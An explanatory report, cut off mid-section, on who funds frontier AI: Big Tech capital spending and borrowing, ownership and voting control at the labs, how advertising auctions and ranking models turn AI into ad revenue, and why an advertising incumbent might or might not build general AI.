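# Who Funds Frontier AI and What They Want: Advertisers, Shareholders, Customers and Executives

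## Who pays for frontier AI, and by what routes does the money arrive?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A small group of American companies does most of the spending. OpenAI and Anthropic are standalone labs, whose main business is building AI models. Alphabet (the parent of Google) and Meta (the parent of Facebook and Instagram) are advertising-funded platforms, which earn most of their revenue by selling advertisers access to their users. Elon Musk's lab xAI is now part of SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle build and rent out much of the computing the labs depend on. Several of these companies say they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work that people do, though there is no agreed test for it.

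Frontier AI is expensive, and most of the money goes on computers. Training a frontier model uses many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and answering users' questions uses more. Spending on the chips and the buildings counts as capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a running tally of the big technology companies' accounts, quotes Alphabet as saying that about 65% of its technical spending in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. The rest went on data centres, which last between seven and 40 years.

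Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, less its capital expenditure. For the quarter to September 2026, Meta (2026) reported $32.79 billion of cash from operations and $34.91 billion of capital expenditure, so its free cash flow was minus $2.12 billion. Meta still made a net profit of $9.86 billion in those three months, but it had to draw on its savings or borrow to cover the cash shortfall.

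The standalone labs tend to quote a run rate instead, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year. A lab that sells $1 billion of AI in one month has a run rate of $12 billion, even if it sold half as much the month before. A fast-growing company's run rate is therefore well above the revenue it books in the year, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

### Five routes

Of all the groups that pay for frontier AI, advertisers do so most indirectly. A shoe company buys space on Instagram to sell shoes, and the purchase gives it no claim on any AI model. Meta's executives put much of the money left after costs into data centres. Advertising brought in $63.06 billion of Meta's $64.60 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or nearly 98%, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026).

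Profits from cloud computing and software take a similar path, through Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google's cloud division. These companies rent computing power to other businesses and spend the proceeds on more of it. DT Next's *Booming Capex* put the backlog of signed contracts at Amazon, Google and Microsoft at almost $1.7 trillion in the summer of 2026, and traced much of its growth to OpenAI and Anthropic. Those two labs pay partly with money from investors, including the cloud companies, so some of the money returns to the companies that invested it. Amazon holds stakes in both labs, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*. A company that owns part of a lab and also sells it chips or computing power is a supplier-investor, and its cloud revenue is weaker evidence of outside demand than it looks.

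Sales of AI products are the most direct route. People subscribe to chatbots, and businesses pay based on how much they use a model. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) puts Anthropic's annualized revenue above $47 billion in May 2026, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. OpenAI's was over $25 billion in February. Large companies sell AI too, and Microsoft has claimed annualized revenue of more than $37 billion for its AI business, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (2026).

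Investors also buy new shares, and they bought many in 2026. Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026) ("hyperscalers" are the largest data-centre operators) reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had raised a combined $255 billion from shares and bonds by June, more than twice the total for all of 2025. SpaceX expected at least another $85 billion from its stock-market debut that month. Existing shareholders contribute when companies keep cash they would otherwise have returned to them through share buybacks. Alphabet and Meta spent over $66 billion on buybacks in the first nine months of 2025. They spent nothing on them in the same months of 2026, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, an article on the Turkish finance site Hisse.net.

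That leaves loans. The simplest is a corporate bond, which the company repays out of its general income. A company can also borrow through a special purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists to borrow money for one project and own the result. A critical letter to the US Treasury Secretary, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), describes one set up for a Meta data centre. The vehicle raised nearly $30 billion, mostly debt. Meta will lease the finished building, and its rent will repay the lenders. According to the letter, this conceals Meta's true financial condition, but "conceals" seems a bit strong. The investment firm PIMCO (2026), which the letter names as a participant in the Meta deal, could add up $822 billion of future lease commitments from the largest operators' own quarterly filings. The companies disclose these commitments but don't count them as debt yet.

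### How much, and how much of it is borrowed

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta do most of the spending. *AI race sends Big Tech's capital spending to stratospheric high* (Day and Bang, 2026) reported in February 2026 that the four together forecast about $650 billion of capital expenditure for the year, roughly 60% more than in 2025, which implies a little over $400 billion in 2025. For comparison, the article listed 21 other large American companies whose expected spending for 2026 totalled $180 billion. They included the biggest carmakers, railroads and defence contractors, as well as Exxon Mobil and Walmart.

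The forecast was already too low by the end of October, when the four companies' own guidance added up to between $720 billion and $740 billion, by Fitzgerald's tally. They had spent over $515 billion of that by the end of September, including more than $210 billion in the third quarter alone. Fitzgerald calculates that the third-quarter figure is 84% of everything they spent in 2024. That puts their 2024 spending at about $250 billion, so annual spending has nearly tripled in two years. Fitzgerald extrapolates that they will likely spend a trillion dollars in 2027, but the companies have so far said only that they will spend considerably more.

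These totals cover everything the companies build because, as the Khaleej Times article points out, companies do not consistently disclose what they spend on AI alone. Amazon's third-quarter figure was $78.7 billion, of which $51.1 billion was for its cloud division. Part of the increase in spending also buys no extra computing, because prices have risen. Microsoft said in April that more expensive components would add $25 billion to its bill for the year. The totals also differ between sources. The Turkish article gives $496.7 billion for the nine months, while Fitzgerald gives over $515 billion for the same period, probably because he includes equipment that companies acquire through finance leases, a form of paying by instalment.

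Planned spending also means different things for different kinds of company. Advisers to the New York Fed (2026) distinguished the hyperscalers, for which AI is one part of a broader business, from "pure-play" AI companies, which have no other business to rely on. SpaceX fits neither description well. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* reports SpaceX's plans, citing the Financial Times.

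| Company type | Main income | Main outside funders | Latest planned spending | Source for spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising-funded platform (Meta, Alphabet) | Advertising; at Alphabet also cloud computing | Bond buyers; lenders to special purpose vehicles | 2026: Meta $135–145 billion, Alphabet $195–205 billion | Fitzgerald |
| Cloud seller (Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle) | Cloud computing and software; at Amazon also retail | Bond buyers and banks | 2026: Amazon about $220 billion, Microsoft $170 billion. Oracle spent $55.7 billion in the year to May 2026 | Fitzgerald; Khaleej Times for Oracle |
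| Standalone lab (OpenAI, Anthropic) | Subscriptions and business use of AI models | Share investors, including suppliers; lenders with suppliers' backing | Anthropic: $50 billion US computing programme, announced November 2025 | Epoch AI |
| SpaceX with xAI | Satellite internet and rocket launches | Stock-market investors since June 2026 | $88.1 billion in 2026, $278 billion in 2027 | Finance.ua |

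The rows should not be added together, because some spending appears twice. Labs rent most of their computing, so a data centre that Microsoft or Amazon builds for a lab appears in the cloud seller's capital expenditure and again, as rent, in the lab's costs. The SpaceX figure for 2027 is more than triple the company's own plan for this year and would exceed what Amazon plans for 2026, though SpaceX joined the stock market only in June. It is probably best read as an ambition until the financing appears.

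Until recently the big four could pay for all this with cash from their operations. In the first nine months of 2025 those operations generated $401.7 billion and the companies spent $257.4 billion on property and equipment, leaving $144.3 billion. In the same months of 2026 they generated $498 billion and spent $496.7 billion, leaving $1.3 billion even using the Turkish article's lower figures for spending.

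Free cash flow varied widely among the companies in the combined figure. In the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft had $18.6 billion. Amazon was short by $33.5 billion, Alphabet by $9.1 billion and Meta by $2.1 billion, according to Finance.ua, citing the Financial Times. In the same quarter a year earlier, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had a combined surplus of $36.4 billion. Microsoft's surplus cannot cover Amazon's shortfall, so some borrowing is necessary.

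Goldman Sachs estimates that debt will fund about one-third of the hyperscalers' capital expenditure in 2026 and 35% in 2027, according to Zeng's *AI Debt Risks Mount*. Cash from operations still narrowly covered the spending, but the companies also pay dividends and buy stakes in labs. They borrow even while they have money in the bank (Meta held $82 billion in cash and securities at the end of September). Analysts also usually count Oracle as a hyperscaler, and its capital expenditure was 174% of its operating cash flow in its last financial year.

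A rough check supports the Goldman figure. *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026), by a bond manager at the investment firm Invesco, lists the hyperscalers' bond sales for 2026: about $99 billion for Amazon, $80 billion for Alphabet, and $25 billion each for Meta and Oracle. The total is $229 billion, or a little under 30% of what the five hyperscalers will spend on roughly current plans. Brill also wrote that Microsoft had issued no debt in 2026, but this appears to be wrong, because *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026) links to a securities filing for a Microsoft bond sale in the eight days from 29 October. The true share is therefore likely somewhat higher, and one-third is a fair working number. A much more precise estimate isn't possible, because once money is in a company's treasury, nobody can tell whether it came from an advertiser or a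 bondholder.

Total borrowing is larger still when all kinds of borrower are included, not just the big companies. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, counted $680 billion of new debt for advanced computing by October 2026 (Schroeder, 2026, *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system*, Reuters). Such debt now makes up nearly a third of what financially sound companies outside the finance industry borrow on the bond market, up from less than 6% three years ago.

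The Fed also found that seven companies, the five hyperscalers plus the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, have more than $3 trillion of commitments that do not appear as debt. These are leases that have yet to start, long-term purchase contracts, and guarantees. Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026) puts the companies' actual debt at under $1 trillion, but the Fed warned against comparing the two figures, according to UA.News' *US Federal Reserve finds over $3 trillion in off-balance-sheet AI obligations*. The $3 trillion is a maximum, with no discount for payments due later. It counts rent due in fifteen years in full, along with guarantees that the companies may never have to honour.

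### From donors to commercial capital

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit, with pledges of $1 billion from wealthy backers, but OpenAI later said donors gave a little over $130 million. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary with a cap on what investors could earn, and Microsoft invested $1 billion the same year. In 2025 OpenAI turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit kept a stake and the power to appoint the company's board.

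Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021, raised money from the start by selling shares rather than taking donations. Its early investors, though, had a declared interest in AI safety. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on the dangers of AI, led a first round of $124 million. Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire and a large donor to similar causes, led a round of $580 million in 2022. From 2023, the large investments came from Google and Amazon, which also sell Anthropic computing power.

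Funding shifted from donors to investors and lenders mostly because the sums grew. In 2026 lenders committed $34.5 billion to buy Google AI chips for Anthropic, enough to draw a little over one gigawatt of electricity. OpenAI's founding pledge, had donors paid it in full, would have covered about 3% of that purchase. Few philanthropists could pay for it, and none has offered to. Investors and lenders can provide the money because they expect to get it back with a return. Anthropic's annualised revenue was below $9 billion when it announced its $50 billion building programme, and Epoch AI has since identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind the programme.

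Computing costs forced the labs to go commercial only because they wanted to stay at the frontier. A nonprofit could have kept doing smaller research with donors' money, as many do. But the founders judged that a lab without the largest models would have little influence over how the technology turned out, and they needed commercial funding to build those models.

### Payer, owner, decider

Different people often fund, own and run a frontier AI company, whereas in a corner shop one person usually does all three. A lot of confusion about who "controls" AI comes from treating these roles as one.

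Meta's money comes from advertisers, and the company belongs to its shareholders. Shareholders have an economic interest, which is a share of the company's value and profits, but this is separate from voting control, the power to decide the questions on which shareholders vote. Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive, has voting control through a special class of shares with ten votes each, although other people own most of the company. In October 2026 Meta announced another class, Class C, which will trade on the stock market from January 2027 and give its holders an economic interest but no vote, as ABC Color's *Meta gana 52.481 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026) reported.

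Investment funds and banks put up the money for Anthropic's new chips. AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only for this deal, buys and owns the machines. Anthropic leases them for five years, decides what to run on them, and pays the rent with money from its customers and shareholders. Broadcom, which profits when more of these chips go into service, has promised to cover much of the lenders' loss if Anthropic stops paying. The loan doesn't give any of the funds or banks a vote at Anthropic.

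OpenAI deliberately separates funding from control. Commercial investors have supplied nearly all the money, but a nonprofit appoints the directors.

Payers without votes still have some influence. Customers can leave, and lenders can set conditions. Brill describes credit investors who now ask for faster repayment, finished buildings instead of construction sites, and stronger protection in the leases. Ordinary shareholders can sell, as Meta's did at the end of July 2026, when its shares fell more than 7% after it disclosed its AI spending. In October, Meta raised the lower end of its spending plan for the year by $5 billion.

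## How does advertising revenue pay for AI, and what does AI return to advertising?

In the third quarter of 2026, Meta had about 51 cents of each dollar of revenue left in cash after paying its day-to-day costs, and it spent 54 cents on capital expenditure. At Alphabet, the figures were 33 cents and 40 cents. Nearly all of Meta's revenue came from advertisers, compared with 64 cents of each dollar at Alphabet, where the cloud division brought in another 24 cents.

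### The accounts

The Alphabet figures below come from IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026) and ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026). The Meta figures come from the results used in the previous section.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Meta | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $64.6 billion | $127.6 billion |
| Advertising revenue | $63.1 billion | $82.0 billion |
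| Growth in advertising revenue over a year | 26% | 11% |
| Cash from operations | $32.8 billion | $42.3 billion |
| Capital expenditure | $34.9 billion | $51.4 billion |
| Free cash flow | −$2.1 billion | −$9.1 billion |

Cash is a better guide than profit here because one-off items have distorted both companies' profits this year. Alphabet made a net profit of $200.9 billion on revenue of $357.3 billion in the nine months to September. Only $26.2 billion of that profit came in the third quarter, so first-half profit was about 76% of first-half revenue, far more than any company makes from selling adverts. Most of the first-half profit probably came from a rise in the value of Alphabet's stakes in other companies. In the third quarter, Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on such stakes, which ABC Color, citing CNBC, attributes to SpaceX and Anthropic.

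Meta's profit has the opposite problem. Its operating profit fell by 37%, mainly because of a $9.89 billion charge for settling claims by 52 attorneys general about social media and teenagers' mental health. Without the charge, operating profit would have been 35% of revenue, down from 40% a year earlier. AI probably explains much of that smaller fall. In its results for 2025, Meta (2026) had warned that infrastructure would cause most of the growth in its expenses this year, through payments to outside cloud companies and higher depreciation (the part of a long-lived asset's cost that is counted against each year's profit). Advertising also has to cover the losses of Meta's headset and glasses division, which the company expects to be $18–19 billion in 2026.

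Meta's cash was already tight in the spring. According to its *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Meta took in $59.4 billion from advertising in the second quarter, spent $31.1 billion on capital expenditure and had only $784 million of free cash flow. It owed $83.66 billion in long-term debt at the end of June. Meta has raised the bottom of its planned spending range for 2026 by $10 billion since its first-quarter results (2026) and left the top unchanged.

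Without the $5.2 billion European fine that Alphabet paid in the third quarter, its free cash flow would have been about minus $3.9 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, calculates that Alphabet must spend another $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its plan for the year. The shortfall will grow unless Alphabet's operations bring in much more cash than they did in the third quarter. Alphabet can easily cover it for now, as it raised $41.1 billion from new bonds and shares in the third quarter and ended the quarter with $265.1 billion in cash and securities.

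Advertising is also no longer the main source of Alphabet's growth. Its quarterly revenue rose by $25.2 billion over the year, of which the cloud division supplied $15.5 billion and advertising about $8 billion. (The $96.30 billion that Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026) gives for advertising is really the revenue of the whole Google Services division, which also sells subscriptions and devices.)

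Meta and Alphabet both credit AI with helping their advertising. Meta claims "substantial incremental advertising revenue" from its AI investments. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, said that AI was increasing the number of Google searches, including commercial ones. Neither statement includes a dollar figure, so estimating the size of the effect requires other evidence.

### How an advertising auction works

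Meta and Google sell most of their adverts by auction. An auction takes place each time there is a space to fill, in the fraction of a second before the person sees it. The details differ between companies and between types of advert, but the basic steps are similar:

1. The platform finds adverts that could fill the space. An advertiser may have asked for women over 30 in Lyon, or may have left the choice of audience to the platform.
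2. Each advertiser bids an amount for a result, such as $20 for a sale. Many advertisers only set a budget and a goal, and the platform's software bids for them.
3. A model predicts the chance that this particular person will buy something after seeing each advert.
4. The platform multiplies each bid by the predicted chance and ranks the adverts by the result. It may also mark down adverts that people tend to hide or complain about.
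5. The advert at the top wins. Under one common rule, the winner pays the smallest amount that would still have won.

Suppose a shoe shop bids $20 per sale, and the model predicts a 0.10% chance that a person who sees the advert will buy shoes. A thousand showings produce one sale on average, so they are worth $20 to the shop. A tent maker bids $30 per sale, but the chance of selling a tent is 0.06%, so a thousand showings are worth $18 to it. The shoe shop wins despite its lower bid and pays $18 per thousand showings.

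If the chance of selling shoes rises to 0.11%, the thousand showings produce 1.1 sales and are worth $22. This increase of a hundredth of a percentage point makes the advertising space 10% more valuable, and a platform like Meta's fills an enormous number of spaces a day.

A better model helps by showing each advert to the people more likely to buy, rather than by making anyone want the product more. For example, a platform's users might be half runners and half campers. Runners have a 0.12% chance of buying from a shoe advert and a 0.08% chance of buying from a tent advert, and for campers the figures are reversed. If the platform can't tell them apart, the average chance of a purchase is 0.10% whichever advert it shows. If its model identifies them correctly three times out of four, the average rises to 0.11%, and a perfect model would raise it to 0.12%.

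The platform may not keep the extra $2. Suppose both advertisers now bid $20 per sale. When the platform can't tell runners from campers, each advert is worth $20 per thousand showings, so the winner has to pay $20 to beat the other. With the better model, a probable runner is worth $22 to the shoe shop but only $18 to the tent maker, so the shoe shop wins and pays $18. The platform earns less, even though the adverts sell more than before.

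The result changes if a second shoe shop joins with the same bid. The second-highest offer for a probable runner is then also $22, so the price becomes $22 and the platform gets the whole gain. Better prediction therefore raises a platform's revenue most reliably when several advertisers compete for the same kind of person. Meta has millions of advertisers, so this is probably closer to the normal case. Advertisers who get more sales for their money may also raise their budgets. Even so, a 10% improvement in sales per showing need not raise the platform's revenue by 10%.

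AI can also increase the number of adverts people see. Facebook and Instagram use models to choose which posts and videos to show, and people who stay longer see more adverts. Meta said in July that time spent on Instagram had grown by more than 10% in a year, and time spent on Facebook video by 9%, mostly because of better recommendations.

In the third quarter Meta showed 10% more adverts than a year earlier and charged 14% more for each, so its advertising revenue grew by about 25%. Not all of the price rise was due to AI. When prices rose by 12% in the second quarter, Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, attributed the rise to better-performing adverts, a stronger economy and exchange rates, without saying how much each contributed.

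Google's growth was slower on both counts. Paid clicks rose by 8% in the third quarter and the cost per click by 4%, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). Together these make about 12%, the same as the growth in Google's search revenue. Clicks had grown by 11% over the first nine months, so their growth was slowing. Yet the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026). Perhaps many of the extra searches had nothing to do with shopping, or people found what they wanted without clicking on an advert. Either way, an increase in searches is weak evidence of a matching increase in advertising revenue.

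### The models that choose and make adverts

Ranking models do most of this work, and they are very different from chatbots. They can't write an email or fix a computer program, and the work doesn't require it. A ranking model uses a record of what someone has watched, clicked on and bought, along with information about an advert, to estimate the probability that the person will click or buy. It learns from past clicks and purchases. It has to respond within milliseconds, and it has to be cheap to run because each showing in the example above is worth a couple of cents at most.

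Running the full ranking model on every available advert would take too long, so platforms usually use a faster retrieval model to pick a short list, which the ranking model then scores. Meta combines its main ranking model, GEM, with models that analyse the order of a person's actions, since someone who looked at tents and then at sleeping bags is probably planning a trip.

Advertisers used to describe the people they wanted to reach. Meta's Advantage+ tools increasingly choose the audience for them, along with where the advert appears and how to divide the budget. Other tools make the advert itself. Meta says more than 9 million small businesses use at least one of its AI tools for creating adverts, which can turn a frame of a product video into a new picture. The two kinds of tool work well together, because an advertiser with twenty versions of an advert gives the ranking model more to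 choose from.

Meta has started to use large language models (LLMs), the general-purpose text models behind chatbots, in this system. An LLM now labels every public post in Instagram's feed and in Reels, its short-video service, by subject, tone and other characteristics, and the ranking models can use those labels. In the second quarter of 2026 Meta also introduced the Meta Generative Recommender, which uses LLMs to predict the best advert from both the advert's content and the person's preferences, instead of scoring every possible advert separately. Meta has put the first such model into the retrieval stage.

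Meta is also training a large model on its recommendation data, and it reports "healthy scaling laws", meaning that results improve predictably as it adds data and computing power. If that continues, more computing power will keep improving its adverts. But this is a recommendation model, so its results don't show whether advertising gives Meta a reason to build general AI.

### How well have the companies measured the gains?

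Meta's largest published figures are an 8.3% increase in clicks on adverts and a 15.7% increase in conversions (results the advertiser wanted, such as sales) on Facebook, both from the second quarter. Li credited these gains to GEM, sequence learning and new models of users' behaviour. Early trials that used LLMs to understand people's preferences raised one type of conversion on Instagram by 1%. Meta also described "notable improvements" from the Generative Recommender, but gave no number. On the published figures, the specialised models have contributed far more than the general-purpose LLMs, although these are newer.

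These are all Meta's own figures, and Li did not explain how the company measured them. Platforms routinely measure such gains with controlled tests, randomly assigning some users to the new model and others to the old one, then comparing the results. Meta probably did something similar, but even a randomised test can exaggerate the gain in two ways.

A test that compares a new model with an old one on separate groups of users can overstate the gain, because both groups may draw on the same advertisers' budgets. If the new model finds buyers quickly, it can use up money that the advertiser would otherwise have spent on the old model's users. The new model then looks better partly because it has made the old model's results worse, and some of the measured gain disappears when every user moves to the new model. Splitting the budgets as well as the users avoids this.

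Recorded sales also include purchases that people would have made without the advert. Someone with a pair of running shoes in an online basket is very likely to buy them, so a model that predicts purchases well will tend to pick that person. Suppose the old model recorded 1.0 sales per thousand showings, of which 0.3 would have happened anyway, and the new model records 1.1, of which 0.4 would have happened anyway. Recorded sales have risen by 10%, but the advert caused 0.7 sales per thousand showings in both cases. To detect this, a test has to withhold the advert from a random group and count how many of them buy.

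Meta's customer stories don't settle the matter either. Underneat, an Indian clothing brand, got a "13% incremental lift" in purchases after it adopted Advantage+. The word "incremental" suggests a test with a group that saw no adverts, but Meta did not describe one. Meta also chose this success from among millions of advertisers. Movida, a Brazilian car rental company, had 44% more daily WhatsApp bookings in a month with a Meta AI agent than in the same period a year before, but bookings might have risen for other reasons.

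Advertising revenue that passes through Meta's Advantage+ has reached a run rate of $75 billion, but this figure doesn't measure how much revenue Advantage+ added. A shop that moves its usual $1,000 budget to the automated tools adds $1,000 to the total, even if it sells no more than before. The run rate has grown from the $60 billion reported for automated tools in PPC Land's *meta reports 26 revenue growth amid infrastructure spending surge* (2025), but Meta's whole business grew almost as fast. The tools' share of revenue rose from about 29% in the third quarter of 2025 to about 31% in the second quarter of 2026, assuming Meta counted the same set of tools both times.

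Mark Zuckerberg argued more broadly in July that Meta's advertising revenue was growing faster in dollars than any other company's, "so these AI investments are paying off". This doesn't really follow, because Google has also invested heavily in AI, and its advertising revenue grew less than half as fast in percentage terms in the third quarter. Meta may be using AI better, but it also put adverts in new places over the same period, including on WhatsApp and throughout Threads, its text-based social network.

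Still, the gains are unlikely to be zero. Advertisers are paying 14% more per advert even though Meta is showing 10% more adverts, and an increase in supply normally pushes prices down. Many of those advertisers can also judge the adverts by their own sales. A real gain of several percent a year seems likely, and 15.7% is better treated as an upper estimate of what Facebook's advertisers gained from that set of changes.

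### Does advertising cover the cost?

The midpoint of Meta's planned capital expenditure for 2026 is $140 billion. If everything Meta buys with that money lasts five years and is then worth nothing, the cost is $28 billion a year. That is about 11% of its current advertising revenue, which is about $252 billion a year at the third-quarter rate.

The answer depends a lot on how long the equipment lasts. The last row of the table is based on Alphabet's figures from the previous section, in which 65% of the money goes on servers and networks that last six years, and on an assumed life of 20 years for the data centres.

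| How long the purchases last | Cost per year | Share of advertising revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Three years for everything | $46.7 billion | 18.5% |
| Five years for everything | $28.0 billion | 11.1% |
| Six years for servers, 20 for data centres | $17.6 billion | 7.0% |

Meta's advertising revenue in the third quarter was about $13 billion higher than a year earlier, which is $52 billion at a yearly rate. If AI caused the whole increase, the added revenue would easily cover the $28 billion. If AI caused only the 14% rise in prices, it would have added about $31 billion a year, which is barely enough, and AI was surely not responsible for the whole price rise. But Meta's revenue might have fallen if the company had not improved while its competitors did, in which case AI has protected some revenue that doesn't appear as growth.

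The comparison also sets this year's spending against the return on earlier, smaller spending, because the AI that raised revenue this year ran largely on computers that Meta bought in previous years. And it counts only one year's purchases. If Meta spent $140 billion every year, the costs would build up to $140 billion a year in the fifth year, more than half of its current advertising revenue. Advertising revenue would have to keep growing quickly to keep up with these costs.

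The $28 billion excludes electricity, repairs and staff. It also excludes the cost of capital, which would be up to $7 billion in the first year at an assumed rate of 5%. Computing that Meta rents from cloud companies is left out, as is rent on data centres partly owned by outside investors. In July Meta announced a venture of this kind with the investment firm BlackRock for a one-gigawatt site in El Paso, Texas. The calculation also treats all extra advertising revenue as available to pay for computers. This is roughly fair when the revenue comes from higher auction prices, because the adverts cost about the same to show.

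The same calculation for Alphabet gives $40 billion a year, or 12% of its advertising revenue, using the midpoint of its plan. The figure is less meaningful for Alphabet because cloud customers pay for much of what it builds.

Only part of Meta's $140 billion is for advertising. Zuckerberg said in July that "a substantial amount" of its computing power goes towards training models "to be a leading lab", but Meta doesn't publish the split. If half of the spending were for advertising, AI would need to add only about 5.6% to advertising revenue to cover that half, which looks achievable on the evidence above. Other revenue, such as subscriptions, business agents or the sale of computing power, would have to cover the remaining $14 billion a year. Meta's apps earned about $1 billion from sources other than advertising in the second quarter. Meta expects its investments in Meta Superintelligence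 Labs, which builds its general-purpose models, to take longer to pay off than those in its core business.

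## Does an advertising company have reason to build general AI?

Companies that depend on advertising have a clear use for models that choose adverts, but a less clear reason to want general AI, which could also write software, answer legal questions and do people's shopping. Advertising seems to give them a good reason to offer a capable AI assistant once a competitor does, but only a weak reason to build the most capable models first.

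### What there is to lose and to gain

Ranking models, which are narrower than LLMs, have so far done far more to improve Meta's adverts. A company interested only in selling adverts could keep improving its ranking models and leave general AI to others.

General AI could also damage the advertising business. Google earns money from a search when someone clicks on an advert next to the results. A person who searches for trainers may see adverts from several shops, whereas a chatbot might recommend a pair. The visitors that chatbots do send to shops also seem to be worth less. TechCentral.ie's *Google looks for ways to recoup billions invested in AI* cites a study of almost 1,900 websites, in which American visitors from ChatGPT adverts brought shops about $0.89 of revenue per visit, compared with $2.45 for visitors from Google's search adverts. Many of the ChatGPT visitors were probably still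 doing research, so some may have bought something later, but shops are still unlikely to pay Google's prices for them.

Google can't keep chatbots off the market by refusing to build one. If people are going to ask a chatbot their questions anyway, Google would rather they used its own, where it can at least try to sell adverts.

A general model can also serve many products at once. Google has Search, the Chrome browser, Android phones, office software and the Gemini chatbot app. The Gemini app has reached 1 billion users, according to *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (Xinhua, 2026). Training a model costs the same however many of these products use it. But this is a better reason to use a general model than to build one. Meta rents models from some of its competitors while it works on its own, as its chief technology officer explains in *Meta’s Path To AI Relevance,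 According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth* (Kantrowitz, 2026). A competitor could raise its prices or cut off access, so a company that rents would be wise to have a decent substitute, though not necessarily the best model in the world.

Selling AI directly makes a company less dependent on adverts. Google's cloud division made an operating profit of $11.12 billion in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 27% of Alphabet's operating profit. A year earlier it made $3.59 billion, equal to about 12%. However, the division's customers include rival labs such as Anthropic, so cloud profits give Google a strong reason to build data centres but a weaker one to build its own frontier models.

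### The replacement effect

Economists have argued about a general version of this problem for over sixty years. Kenneth Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, compared a monopolist's incentive to invent with that of a firm in a competitive market. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, explains that a firm's incentive is the difference between its profit with the invention and its profit without it. A monopolist already makes a large profit, and the invention partly replaces that profit instead of adding to it, which economists call the replacement effect.

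Suppose a company with a dominant search engine earns 100 if nobody launches a chatbot, and 60 if it launches one itself. Launching would reduce its earnings by 40. A newcomer has no search profits to lose, so it would gain from launching the same chatbot even if it earned only 10.

Arrow's result concerns cheaper ways to make an existing product, and it can reverse for new products. *Product Innovation Incentives* compares a monopolist that would sell both the old product and the new one with a newcomer that would compete against the old one. In the paper's model, the monopolist has the stronger incentive to innovate if the new product is the better of the two. The monopolist can set both prices together, so the products don't undercut each other.

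Richard Gilbert and David Newbery pointed out in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982) that the monopolist may lose its profit anyway. In their model, a monopolist and a newcomer bid for the patent on a substitute product, and the two firms have to compete if the newcomer wins. The newcomer will bid at most what it would earn as a competitor. The monopolist will bid up to the profit it would lose to competition, which is usually more because competition reduces the firms' total profit. So the monopolist buys the patent to keep the newcomer out, and may never use it.

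The search company's choice changes once a rival might launch. Suppose that it earns 30 if only the rival launches, and that the chance of this is *p* if the company waits. On average, waiting is worth

100 × (1 − *p*) + 30 × *p* = 100 − 70*p*

Launching is worth 60 whatever the rival does, while waiting is worth 100 − 70*p*, where *p* is the chance that the rival launches. Launching is therefore the better choice when *p* is greater than 40/70, or about 57%. If *p* is 25%, waiting is worth 82.5 and the company should keep its chatbot in the laboratory. If *p* is 75%, waiting is worth only 47.5 and the company should launch.

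The threshold depends heavily on the figures. If launching cost the company 4 instead of 40, it should launch at any chance above about 6%. If launching still cost 40 but the company could copy a rival quickly and earn 50 instead of 30, waiting would be worth 100 − 50*p* and the threshold would rise to 80%.

A company that can catch up quickly therefore has a reason to build a chatbot and not release it. If the chance of a rival's launch is 50%, suppose that waiting with a chatbot ready is worth 75, waiting without one is worth 65, and launching is worth 60. The company should be willing to pay up to 10 for the research and then keep the chatbot to itself. The fact that a company has developed general AI therefore doesn't show that it wants people to use it.

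Gilbert and Newbery's argument fits chatbots less well than patents. No patent gives one company the only chatbot, so Google could not have kept OpenAI out by launching one early. Jennifer Reinganum's *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1983) also showed that a newcomer may try harder than the incumbent when nobody knows who will succeed and the invention would make the old product obsolete. The incumbent has less reason to hurry because it earns money from the old product in the meantime.

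Uncertainty about the rival can have the opposite effect. Hsu and Lambrecht's *Preemptive Patenting under Uncertainty and Asymmetric Information* studies an incumbent that doesn't know how much its challenger would have to invest. Even a small chance of losing the patent can lead the incumbent to invest as soon as doing so is no worse than being beaten. A company worried about being beaten might therefore invest well before the 57% in the example.

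### Google before and after ChatGPT

Two Google researchers built a chatbot well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They hoped it would change how people searched the internet, but executives feared it could hurt Google's search advertising and reputation, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened*.

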